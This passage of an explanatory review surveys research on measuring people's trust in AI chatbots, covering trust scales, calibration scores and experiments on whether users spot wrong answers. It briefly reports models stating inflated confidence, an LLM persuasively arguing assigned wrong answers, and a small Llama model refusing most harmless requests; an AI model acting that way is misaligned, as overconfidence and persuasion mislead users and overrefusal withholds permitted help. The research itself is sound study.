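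Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this is justified for AI. Each of their 1,485 US participants watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one video the system worked well, and in the other it failed. The failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants completed the Jian scale with "system" changed to "AI".

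Scharowski and colleagues then used several measures to compare how well two models fitted the ratings, one with a single factor and one with separate factors for trust and distrust. The comparative fit index, which should be at least 0.95, was 0.887 with one factor and 0.952 with two. The root mean square error of approximation, which should be below 0.06, was 0.157 with one factor and 0.103 with two, so the second model was better but still not good by this measure. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other.

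A single average hides this difference, because three people could get the same score for different reasons. Suppose Ruth has learned to trust her chatbot with packing lists but is very wary of what it says about airline rules. Her cousin has never used a chatbot and has no reason to feel strongly either way. A third person chooses 4 for every item.

| Person | Trust | Distrust | Distrust reversed | Average of 12 items |
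|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Her cousin | 2.0 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Third person | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

All three have the same average, but they need different things. The cousin needs some experience of chatbots, while Ruth already has reasons both to use hers and to check it. Scharowski and colleagues consider Ruth's combination the most desirable, as long as she trusts the chatbot on tasks it does well and distrusts it on tasks it does badly. The two scores don't show whether she does, so a researcher would have to ask about each task separately.

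People like Ruth may be rare, because most participants who reported high trust reported low distrust. The second factor could also come partly from the wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes misread negative items, which can make those items form a separate factor. They reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that the two had different links with emotion. Trust had a correlation of 0.41 with positive feelings and distrust had one of −0.17, but these figures would be the same size if distrust were simply the reverse of trust.

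This evidence is not conclusive, because some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the statement. That habit would strengthen the correlation between trust and positive feelings and weaken the negative correlation between distrust and positive feelings. Reporting two scores is still sensible, since anyone who wants a single average can calculate it from them.

The scale clearly distinguished good systems from bad ones. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and average distrust was 2.31 for the good one and 4.81 for the bad one. But the bad chatbot's errors were so obvious that few people would miss them. The experiment does not show whether the scale could detect a smaller difference, such as between chatbots that are right 80 percent and 90 percent of the time.

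### Closeness and reliance in TILLMI

*Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scale designed specifically for LLMs, the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI). Drawing on research on colleagues at work, it distinguishes cognitive trust, a reasoned judgement that someone is competent and reliable, from affective trust, an emotional bond. The researchers wrote four items for each kind and tried them out on simulated respondents generated by GPT-4. They then surveyed 1,000 people in the US, but the main tests of the scale used only the 521 who had ever used an LLM.

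De Duro and colleagues dropped two items that were linked to both factors, which left three for each. They call the affective factor "closeness"; its items cover dismay at being without LLMs, sharing worries about one's wellbeing with them, and spending time on improving prompts. They call the cognitive factor "reliance", although it consists of self-reports rather than observed behavior. Alpha was 0.89 for closeness and 0.78 for reliance.

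It is doubtful that the two factors are distinct. In the final test, the correlation between them was 0.94, so people who were high on one were nearly always high on the other. Earlier in the analysis, De Duro and colleagues treated a correlation below 0.85 as a sign that both factors were worth keeping. They keep the distinction partly because of earlier theory and partly because only reliance was related to cognitive flexibility, with a correlation of just 0.07.

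One item they dropped was about whether LLMs work competently and precisely, without hallucinations (made-up statements). They argue that the remaining items contain the same information. That may be true for predicting the overall score, but comparing users' beliefs with a model's accuracy requires a direct question about accuracy.

Another item, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine," has a wording problem. Agreement counts as trust, but a cautious user who checks everything might also agree. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded only to the opening words. Splitting the statement into two items would be better.

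The questions in TILLMI are about LLMs in general. Some newer scales are narrower. For example, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale for trust in health advice generated by AI. A narrow scale makes it clearer what people are judging, but its scores are harder to compare with scores from scales for other uses.

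### Comparing ratings with benchmark scores

PT-LLM-8 takes its qualities from TrustLLM, which makes it easier to compare users' ratings of a model with the model's test scores. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest this comparison but have not done it. There are still several obstacles to subtracting the test scores from the ratings to find out whether users trust a model too much.

Of the eight qualities, only truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy have both a rating and a test score. TrustLLM has no tests of transparency or accountability. Yankouskaya and colleagues replaced machine ethics with compliance with laws because they thought users could not reliably judge a model's ethics.

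Items in PT-LLM-8 may measure something different from the TrustLLM categories with the same names. In TrustLLM, robustness means steady performance when inputs change, but the robustness item in PT-LLM-8 is about performing well "across different topics and situation[s]". A model could answer questions on every subject and still change its answers when someone rephrases the questions. The privacy item is about whether personal data is handled securely. That depends largely on how a company stores the data, which researchers cannot find out by putting test questions to the model.

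Users also seem to form one overall impression of a model, which affects their ratings of every quality. They do distinguish somewhat between qualities, giving average ratings of 5.9 for keeping data secure and 7.9 for performing well across topics. But the ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a user's high rating for privacy may mostly reflect how useful the model has been. A model's test results can vary far more from one quality to another. For example, the small Llama model avoided harmful answers partly by refusing most harmless requests.

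Ratings and test scores are in different units, so it would be more realistic to compare rankings. A researcher could record which model and version each person uses, then check whether people whose models do better on privacy tests also give higher privacy ratings. This would show whether users' perceptions follow real differences between models, but not whether their expectations are too high overall.

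### Asking for probabilities

To compare Ruth's beliefs directly with the model's accuracy, a researcher can ask her how likely an answer is to be right, from 0 to 100 percent. Her reply is her human confidence in that answer. The researcher can also ask how many of 100 baggage answers she expects to be right. She might feel 90 percent sure of each answer as she reads it but expect only 75 of 100 to be right when she thinks back over her experience. The first question suits a study of whether she can spot wrong answers, and the second suits a study of her general opinion of the model.

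Both questions need a clear definition of "right". If the chatbot gives the correct size limit for a cabin bag but the wrong fee, Ruth may count the answer as mostly right while the researcher marks it wrong. Her trust would then look excessive. It also helps to explain that 50 percent means she thinks the answer is as likely to be right as wrong, because some people use it to mean they have no idea.

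### Paying for honest answers

If nothing depends on her answer, Ruth may say 90 percent because it sounds decisive or because she wants to finish the survey. Researchers can give her a reason to report what she believes by paying her more for a lower Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability she states and the outcome.

Suppose she starts with £1 for each answer she judges and loses the Brier score in pounds. If she says 0.9, she loses 1p when the answer is right and 81p when it is wrong. If she privately believes that the probability is 0.7, her expected losses are:

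- Saying 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- Saying 0.9: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

She therefore expects to lose 4p more by exaggerating. The same is true of any other false reply. If she believes *p* and says *q*, her expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Her reply affects only the last term, which is zero when she says exactly what she believes and positive otherwise.

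The distance must be squared, because otherwise she would earn more by claiming to be certain. If she believed the probability was 0.7 and lost the plain distance between her reply and the outcome, she would lose 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average by replying 0.7, but only 0.30 by replying 1.

Brier payments barely penalize small errors. Being 10 points away from her real belief costs Ruth only 1p on average. A cautious person might also say 0.5, which loses exactly 25p whatever happens, rather than give an honest reply that could lose 49p. Larger stakes help with the first problem but make the second worse. The researcher can avoid the second by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. An honest reply would then give Ruth a 79 percent chance of winning, and saying 0.5 would give her 75 percent, so she should prefer the honest reply however cautious she is.

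A simpler method is to offer her a choice of bets, so that she doesn't have to understand a formula or name a probability. She can win £5 if the chatbot's answer is right, or £5 if she draws a red ball from a bag in which 60 of the 100 balls are red. The researcher repeats the offer with 70 red balls, then 80, and then carries out one of her choices, picked at random. If she bets on the chatbot when there are 60 red balls but on the bag when there are 80, and finds it hard to choose at 70, her confidence in the answer is about 70 percent.

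Paying participants can also change how they behave. If Ruth earns money both for making correct travel decisions and for stating accurate probabilities, she can follow the chatbot's advice but understate her confidence in it, so that she loses less if the advice is wrong. Paying her for only one of the two, chosen at random afterwards, prevents this. Payment may also lead her to examine answers more carefully than she would at an airport, so her replies may be honest but unlike her everyday judgement.

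### Whether ratings predict behaviour

If trust questionnaires are valid, people who report more trust should usually rely on AI more. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight factual claims with the help of an AI system that was wrong on half of them. For each claim, they could accept the system's verdict or do more research. People who later reported more trust had accepted its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.425), so differences in trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variance in acceptance. More trusting people also used the evidence behind the verdicts less (a correlation of −0.29).

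The positive overall correlation between trust and acceptance needs checking. It is hard to reconcile with the published correlations within the three experimental groups, which are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), since the groups did not differ significantly in either trust or acceptance. Participants rated their trust after the task, so their experience of the system may have shaped their ratings.

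Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided the timing problem by asking for a trust rating before each decision they wanted to predict. Doctors diagnosed 30 cases with a simulated AI assistant. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses in later cases, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of the assistant's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

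Scharowski and colleagues advise against measuring trust with a single question, but the Jian scale would have required 360 replies from each doctor. A single question is a reasonable compromise when trust may change from case to case. The doctors earned a bonus for correct decisions but not for honest trust ratings, and most LLM users don't learn the right answer each time.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an LLM that argued for the right answer in all four conversations or the wrong answer in all four. In a fifth conversation, the LLM always argued for a wrong answer. Among people who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, it persuaded 67 percent if it had been right before and 21 percent if it had been wrong. They also rated the LLM that had been right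 as more reliable and less deceptive.

Among people who received no feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their ratings of how deceptive the LLM was differed clearly depending on its record. They seem to have noticed something about the LLM that did not affect whether they followed its advice.

In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less. The study's explanation is that trust depends mostly on how knowledgeable a source seems, while reliance also depends on social factors. For example, a student may trust a professor more but find it easier to ask a chatbot.

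Some researchers therefore argue that a modest correlation is no reason to abandon questionnaires. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a decision people make case by case. Scharowski and colleagues add that a study of behaviour alone does not measure trust. Measuring both trust and reliance can also help identify a remedy. If Ruth relies on bad baggage advice because she believes it, more accurate information about the chatbot may help. If she already doubts the advice but has no other source at the airport, another warning will probably change nothing, and a link to the airline's rules would be more useful.

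This defence is limited because a weak correlation can also mean that one of the measures is poor. Eight decisions give only a rough measure of how much someone relies on AI, as does a badly worded questionnaire item of how much they trust it. But some evidence suggests that asking people provides information that their behaviour does not. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating users' trust from their interactions with the assistant alone, and none accurately identified when trust was high or low.

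## Comparing users' confidence in answers with the answers' accuracy

When users state how likely they think an answer is to be right, researchers can score these probabilities against the truth, just as they score a model's. Scoring both shows whether users are too trusting, and whether the model had information about its own errors that never reached them. The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose questions with definite answers that participants would struggle to answer alone. Otherwise they can ignore the model and rely on what they know. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would find it hard to check the result.
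2. Record the model's confidence in each answer. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher can read the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D, which add up to 100 percent. Asking the model about each option separately is riskier. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the four percentages added up to between 198 and 315 percent, depending on the method, when each option appeared to be the model's own answer.
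3. Show participants the question and the model's answer, worded as an ordinary user would see it, without the model's confidence as a number.
4. Ask how likely the answer is to be right, before revealing whether it is. Participants must not look it up.
5. Score both sets of probabilities with the same formulas.

When a model's internal probabilities aren't available, the second step needs a separate request to the model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) showed each model its own answer and had it choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers converted these labels to probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

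### Ten answers and three users

In the earlier example, Ruth's chatbot got six of ten questions right. Its corrected confidence is 0.8 for five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 for the other five, two of which are right. Ruth doesn't see these numbers. She puts her own confidence that the answers are right at 0.9 for five of them and 0.7 for the other five, and three answers in each of her groups are right.

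Ruth's average confidence is 0.8 and the answers' accuracy is 0.6, so her signed gap is +0.20. Her ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.7| = 0.20. She is more confident in the right answer in 6 of the 24 pairs, and another 12 are ties, which each count as half. Her AUROC is therefore (6 + 6) ÷ 24 = 0.50, the same as guessing.

Two friends judge the same chatbot answers. Omar says 0.6 every time. Lena is good at noticing when the chatbot's confidence is low, but her number is always 0.1 too high. She says 0.9 when its confidence is 0.8 and 0.5 when it is 0.4.

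| | Signed gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Ruth | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Omar | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Lena | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Omar, like the forecaster that always said 60 percent, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell good answers from bad. Lena is worse calibrated, but her confidence is far more useful to a traveller who has time to check only a few answers. Her mistake is also easier to correct, because she only has to subtract 0.1 from her confidence in each answer. Adjusting Omar's or Ruth's confidence in this way would not help them choose which answers to check.

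Even Lena's AUROC of 0.71 is modest. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), it is about the average published for models' own confidence. In the paper's simulation, a model with that AUROC would have to withhold 52 percent of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent.

Studies should report the signed gap and ECE together because either can be misleading alone. A user whose confidence is 0.2 too high on half the answers and 0.2 too low on the rest has a signed gap of 0 and an ECE of 0.20.

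ECE needs many answers in each bin, so researchers often pool all their participants' answers, which can hide individual users' errors. Suppose two users each rate ten answers and report 0.7 confidence in every one. Nine of the answers the first user rated are correct, as are five of those the second user rated. The pooled accuracy is 14 out of 20, or 0.7, so the pooled ECE is 0, even though the first user's confidence is 0.2 too low and the second's is 0.2 too high.

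Researchers can calculate AUROC for each person, but it is undefined for anyone whose answers were all right or all wrong, because it compares confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which asked people how sure they were of their own answers on a short test, had to exclude 64 of the 146 people in one group for this reason. Longer tests help, but even with 40 answers, one person's AUROC has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 in either direction. The average over many people is much more reliable than any individual's score.

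### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment with 301 people in the US, who each judged 40 answers. The answers came from three models that are now outdated. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words.

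For the exam questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to the four options. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". They chose questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which made the test harder than the original collections.

The first 122 participants saw each answer with the model's default explanation. The table compares their confidence with the models'. The "matched wording" rows come from a later stage of the study, in which explanations sounded more or less sure depending on the model's confidence.

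| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC: people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People were too confident in the models' exam answers and only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, so the explanations left out available information about likely errors.

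Some of the difference in AUROC between people and models may come from how ties were scored. Like Rabanser and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues give a formula that awards no credit for ties, which would reduce Ruth's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.25. If their analysis used it, the formula would have lowered people's AUROC more than models', because models' internal probabilities rarely tie.

Steyvers and colleagues define the *calibration gap* as the difference between people's calibration and the model's, and the *discrimination gap* as the corresponding difference in AUROC. With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5, 0.137 for PaLM2 and 0.024 for GPT-4o mini.

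That last figure doesn't show that people judged GPT-4o mini accurately, because the calibration gap compares people with the model's confidence, not directly with the truth. A small gap can mean that both are poorly calibrated, and people's ECE for GPT-4o mini was still 0.165. The model tended to be underconfident, and with matched wording people became better calibrated than the model, which made the gap negative.

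Users can also trust a model too much when the calibration gap is zero. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by 9 points on average. A user who adopted the models' percentages exactly would have a calibration gap of zero but a signed gap of +9 points. A study of whether people trust a model too much should therefore report the signed gap first, and use the calibration gap to find out whether better communication could help.

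### How wording and length change confidence

To find out what people were responding to, Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 participants nine kinds of explanation. Each began by expressing low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). Each was long, short, or limited to the answer and how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations and 34 for the short ones.

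Participants were clearly less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". They were also more confident when an explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them judge whether the answer was correct. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's confidence, so "I am sure" often accompanied a doubtful answer.

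The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, using only the judgements in which a participant had happened to see the matching version. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "I am not sure" up to a confidence of 0.65, "I am somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "I am sure" above that. The discrimination gap narrowed for all three models, and people's ECE fell.

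This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new participants. For GPT-3.5, people's AUROC was 0.589 with default explanations, 0.694 with the best cut-offs, and 0.649 averaged over all the cut-offs tried. Matching wording to confidence still seems to help, but the average gain is roughly half the best one. An experiment with another 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, produced similar results.

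In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33 percent of cases and the model was right in 39 percent. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because someone who learns that answer C is doubtful still has to work out whether A, B or D is right. The result might be different for people who could consult another source.

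Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than they should. One is that developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has generated an answer, it may produce whatever text best supports it. The experiments do not test either idea.

### Whether the result holds for newer models

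Later experiments suggest that people still find it hard to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the newest models in these experiments are from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole design with a model released in 2026.

The experiment by Palod and colleagues comes closest to making this comparison. It used DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. They divided 125 people into five groups. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

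Participants judged each answer to be correct or incorrect, so there are only two levels of confidence. In that case, the AUROC formula reduces to

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ 2

The last column of the table applies this to the published shares.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
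| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.531 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.575 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.580 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.604 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.605 |

The best of these values are close to the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found with default explanations, despite the newer model and harder questions. Palod and colleagues conclude that both reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments but not for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged.

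They recommend showing users arguments for and against an answer, the condition in which users accepted wrong answers least often. The idea is worth testing further, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54 to 47 percent could be chance.

Reasoning may help so little partly because people judge it by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws. Those who agreed with the model's verdict reported more trust and noticed fewer errors.

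The finding that people overestimate models' accuracy on average is harder to generalize to current models than the finding that they are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. If users are 80 percent confident in a model that is right 55 percent of the time, their signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) is +25 points. If a new model is right 90 percent of the time and their confidence stays the same, the gap becomes −10. Users can thus go from overconfident to underconfident just because the model is more accurate, and they may be no better at spotting its remaining errors.

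*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions and found that the most accurate model did not have the best-calibrated confidence, and that newer models were sometimes worse calibrated than older ones.

### Confidence in one's own answer after using a model

Some experiments ask people how sure they are of their own answer after seeing the model's. This differs from confidence in the model, since a person may reject its advice, but it matters when people act on their answers.

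In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions, saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. At first, they overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points. Seeing the model's answer made them 5.6 to 7 points more accurate but raised their confidence by even more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer, and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's stated confidence.

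This seems to conflict with the finding that matching an explanation's wording to model confidence improves people's judgement, probably because the two studies used different signals. Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Sun, Li and colleagues used percentages that the models stated, which were about 20 points too high even for the best model. Answers in which a model stated 80 to 90 percent confidence made participants more overconfident but no more accurate.

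People may also assume that an AI system is confident in its answers. In seven experiments for *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, Colombatto and Fleming found that participants attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who behaved identically. The effect was weaker when the task was to identify emotions. It also depended on participants' existing beliefs about the system's abilities, so rewording the system's answers may not remove the effect completely.

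### Whether knowledge of the subject helps

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on similar questions in each subject. Those who rated themselves above 50 percent were not reliably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers. Their AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the two groups had almost the same ECE. But participants were rating their own knowledge, and few had any specialist training.

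Knowing the answer to the particular question seems to matter more. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80 percent of the time if they had said they knew the solution immediately, compared with 47 percent if they had said they could not solve the problem.

Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations with GPT-4.5, which argued for answers the researchers had assigned to it. In participants' first conversations, which were about questions they felt very sure of, the model persuaded 84 percent of those it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer and 57 percent when it argued for the wrong one. In later conversations about the questions they were least sure of, which are the ones people are most likely to need help with, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer.

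The same conversations made people much surer without making them more accurate. In the experiment in which participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, their confidence in their answers to these difficult questions rose from 21 to 76 percent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent. Jones and colleagues treat 0 on the confidence scale as a coin toss and 100 as certainty, so 21 and 76 percent correspond to probabilities of being right of about 0.60 and 0.88. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from about 10 points to about 40. The model was set up to argue against every participant's first answer and to be wrong half the time, so an ordinary chatbot would probably widen the gap less.

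None of these experiments tested professionals on answers in their own field. Doctors and lawyers should recognise more errors than laypeople, but it is unclear how well they could judge answers near the limits of their knowledge.

### Whether people improve with practice

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI system's overconfidence. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw a simulated system's guess at which colour had the most dots and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the guess was right and immediately learned the answer. There were actually equal numbers of each colour, so participants could do well only by learning what the percentages meant.

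When the system was overconfident, participants' judgements were right 55 percent of the time in the first ten of fifty rounds and 87 percent in the last ten. They learned roughly as well when the system was underconfident. When high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong, they improved from 42 to 69 percent, but 44 percent of them never learned the pattern.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that converts the system's stated confidence, *c*, into the probability that the user thinks it is right, *v*:

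ln(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

*b* is the user's baseline trust and *w* is their sensitivity to the system's confidence. Someone who takes the percentages at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. The average participant started with a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69, so they interpreted a stated 50 percent as 65 percent and a stated 10 percent as 29 percent. After each round, *b* and *w* shift in proportion to how far *v* was from the outcome.

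The formula also shows why discrimination is harder to repair than calibration. A wrong *b* makes every estimate too high or too low but doesn't change the order of the answers, so the user can still tell better answers from worse ones. If *w* is zero, the user ignores the system's confidence and is in the same position as Omar.

These conditions were ideal for learning. The simulated system's confidence was so informative that a perfect observer could have told whether a guess was right 97 percent of the time, far more often than LLMs' confidence usually allows. Participants also saw a number instead of a persuasive paragraph.

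Practice without feedback seems to help much less. Jones and colleagues found this again in another experiment, where the model persuaded 90 percent of participants if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 89 percent if it had been wrong in all four. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants also rated how often the model had been wrong, and their average rating was 4.0 whether it had been wrong every time or half the time.

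Practice may still help people judge their own work more accurately. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who worked on biology problems with and without LLMs, often over long sessions. Both groups were overconfident, but those with LLMs were better calibrated because they scored higher at the same level of confidence. By contrast, in an Aalto University study described in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, participants usually entered a single prompt and accepted the result. The researchers think requiring several prompts might give users more cues for judging their performance, but they have not yet shown that it does.

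## Measuring whether users know which tasks a model can do

Users have to predict whether a model can do a task before they hand it over, when there is no answer yet to check for clues such as a hedge or a contradiction. For example, if Ruth wants her chatbot to rebook a cancelled flight while she sleeps, she has to decide beforehand whether it can. People who are good at judging answers may be bad at making these predictions, and vice versa.

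Forecasts matter more as people hand over longer tasks, because checking the result can take as long as doing the work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated delegated work in 52 professional fields and found that even leading models corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content over many steps. The errors were sparse but severe, so a user who checked only a few passages could easily miss them.

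Participants see a list of tasks and, before seeing any output, state how likely the model is to succeed at each. The researcher then runs the model several times on every task and can score the forecasts with the same formulas as judgements of answers, such as the signed gap and AUROC.

### When a model is worth using

How sure a user needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that a success is worth *b* to the user, compared with not using the model, and that a failure costs *c*. If the probability of success is *p*, the expected gain from using the model is

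*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is positive when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If a correct rebooking saves Ruth time she values at £20, and a wrong one would cost her £180, she should use the chatbot only if its chance of success is above 90 percent, which is 180 ÷ (180 + 20). For a restaurant tip, where a bad suggestion might hurt her about as much as a good one helps her, 50 percent is enough.

Under this rule, a less capable model can be more useful than a more capable one. In the made-up example below, a success adds 1 point and a failure subtracts 9, so the threshold is again 90 percent.

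| | Success on all tasks | Success on the tasks people give it | Average gain per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 95% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 |
| Model B | 85% | 88% | 0.88 − 0.12 × 9 = −0.20 |

People who used either model for every task would lose 2.00 points per use with A and 0.50 with B. Model A comes out ahead only because its users can tell which tasks it can do. Their choices of when to use it raise its success rate by 25 percentage points, compared with 3 for B's users.

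At lower stakes, B may be the better model if people use it for more tasks. Suppose a failure deducts only 1 point, so the gain per use is 0.90 points for A and 0.76 for B. If people give A 40 tasks and B 80, they gain 36 points from A and about 61 from B. A study should therefore report both how many tasks people hand over and how many of those succeed.

### The human generalization function

Nobody can try a model on every task, so people generalise from the few they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this process the human generalization function. It takes a question and the model's response, and returns a person's belief about whether the model would answer another question correctly.

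They give an example of how generalising can go wrong. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. Although the second model is more capable, a user who has seen it succeed may trust it with all of mathematics, including single-variable calculus, and so encounter more errors than a user of the first model.

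To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked participants how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how an LLM had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey did not name an LLM. It produced 18,972 pairs of estimates on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

With randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used its predictions to choose most of the later pairs. On 492 new pairs, BERT's AUROC was 0.81, so people's generalisations follow patterns that software can learn. Its predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted chances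 of 46 percent and 32 percent.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight LLMs, and compared those estimates with the models' real answers. Their score runs from 0 to 1 (higher is better). The higher the user's threshold, the more weight the score gives to questions the model gets wrong. The table compares GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, with Alpaca, a small model.

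| Threshold for using the model | GPT-4 | Alpaca | GPT-4's rank among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 | First |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | First |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 | Joint fifth |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 | Last |

The paper concludes that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them. The evidence is weak. GPT-4 still came first at a threshold of 90 percent, and at 99 percent it trailed by only 0.013, in a calculation based on 500 sampled pairs of questions.

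The score also differs from the gain per use. At the 99 percent threshold, each question the model gets wrong counts 99 times as much as one it gets right, so the score depends almost entirely on how likely people think the model is to be right on the questions it gets wrong. BERT estimates that people would give both models a just over 60 percent chance of being right on those questions, with GPT-4's figure only a point or two higher. GPT-4 therefore gets almost no credit for making fewer errors. Someone who held beliefs like these and required a 99 percent chance of a correct answer would probably not use either model.

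The study is best read as showing that a better model could leave its users worse off, and as offering a way to check whether it does. It did not observe anyone giving a model real tasks, and all eight models are long out of date. Newer experiments have people make real choices, but with simulated systems or specially built agents instead of the leading models of 2026.

### Whether errors fall where people expect them

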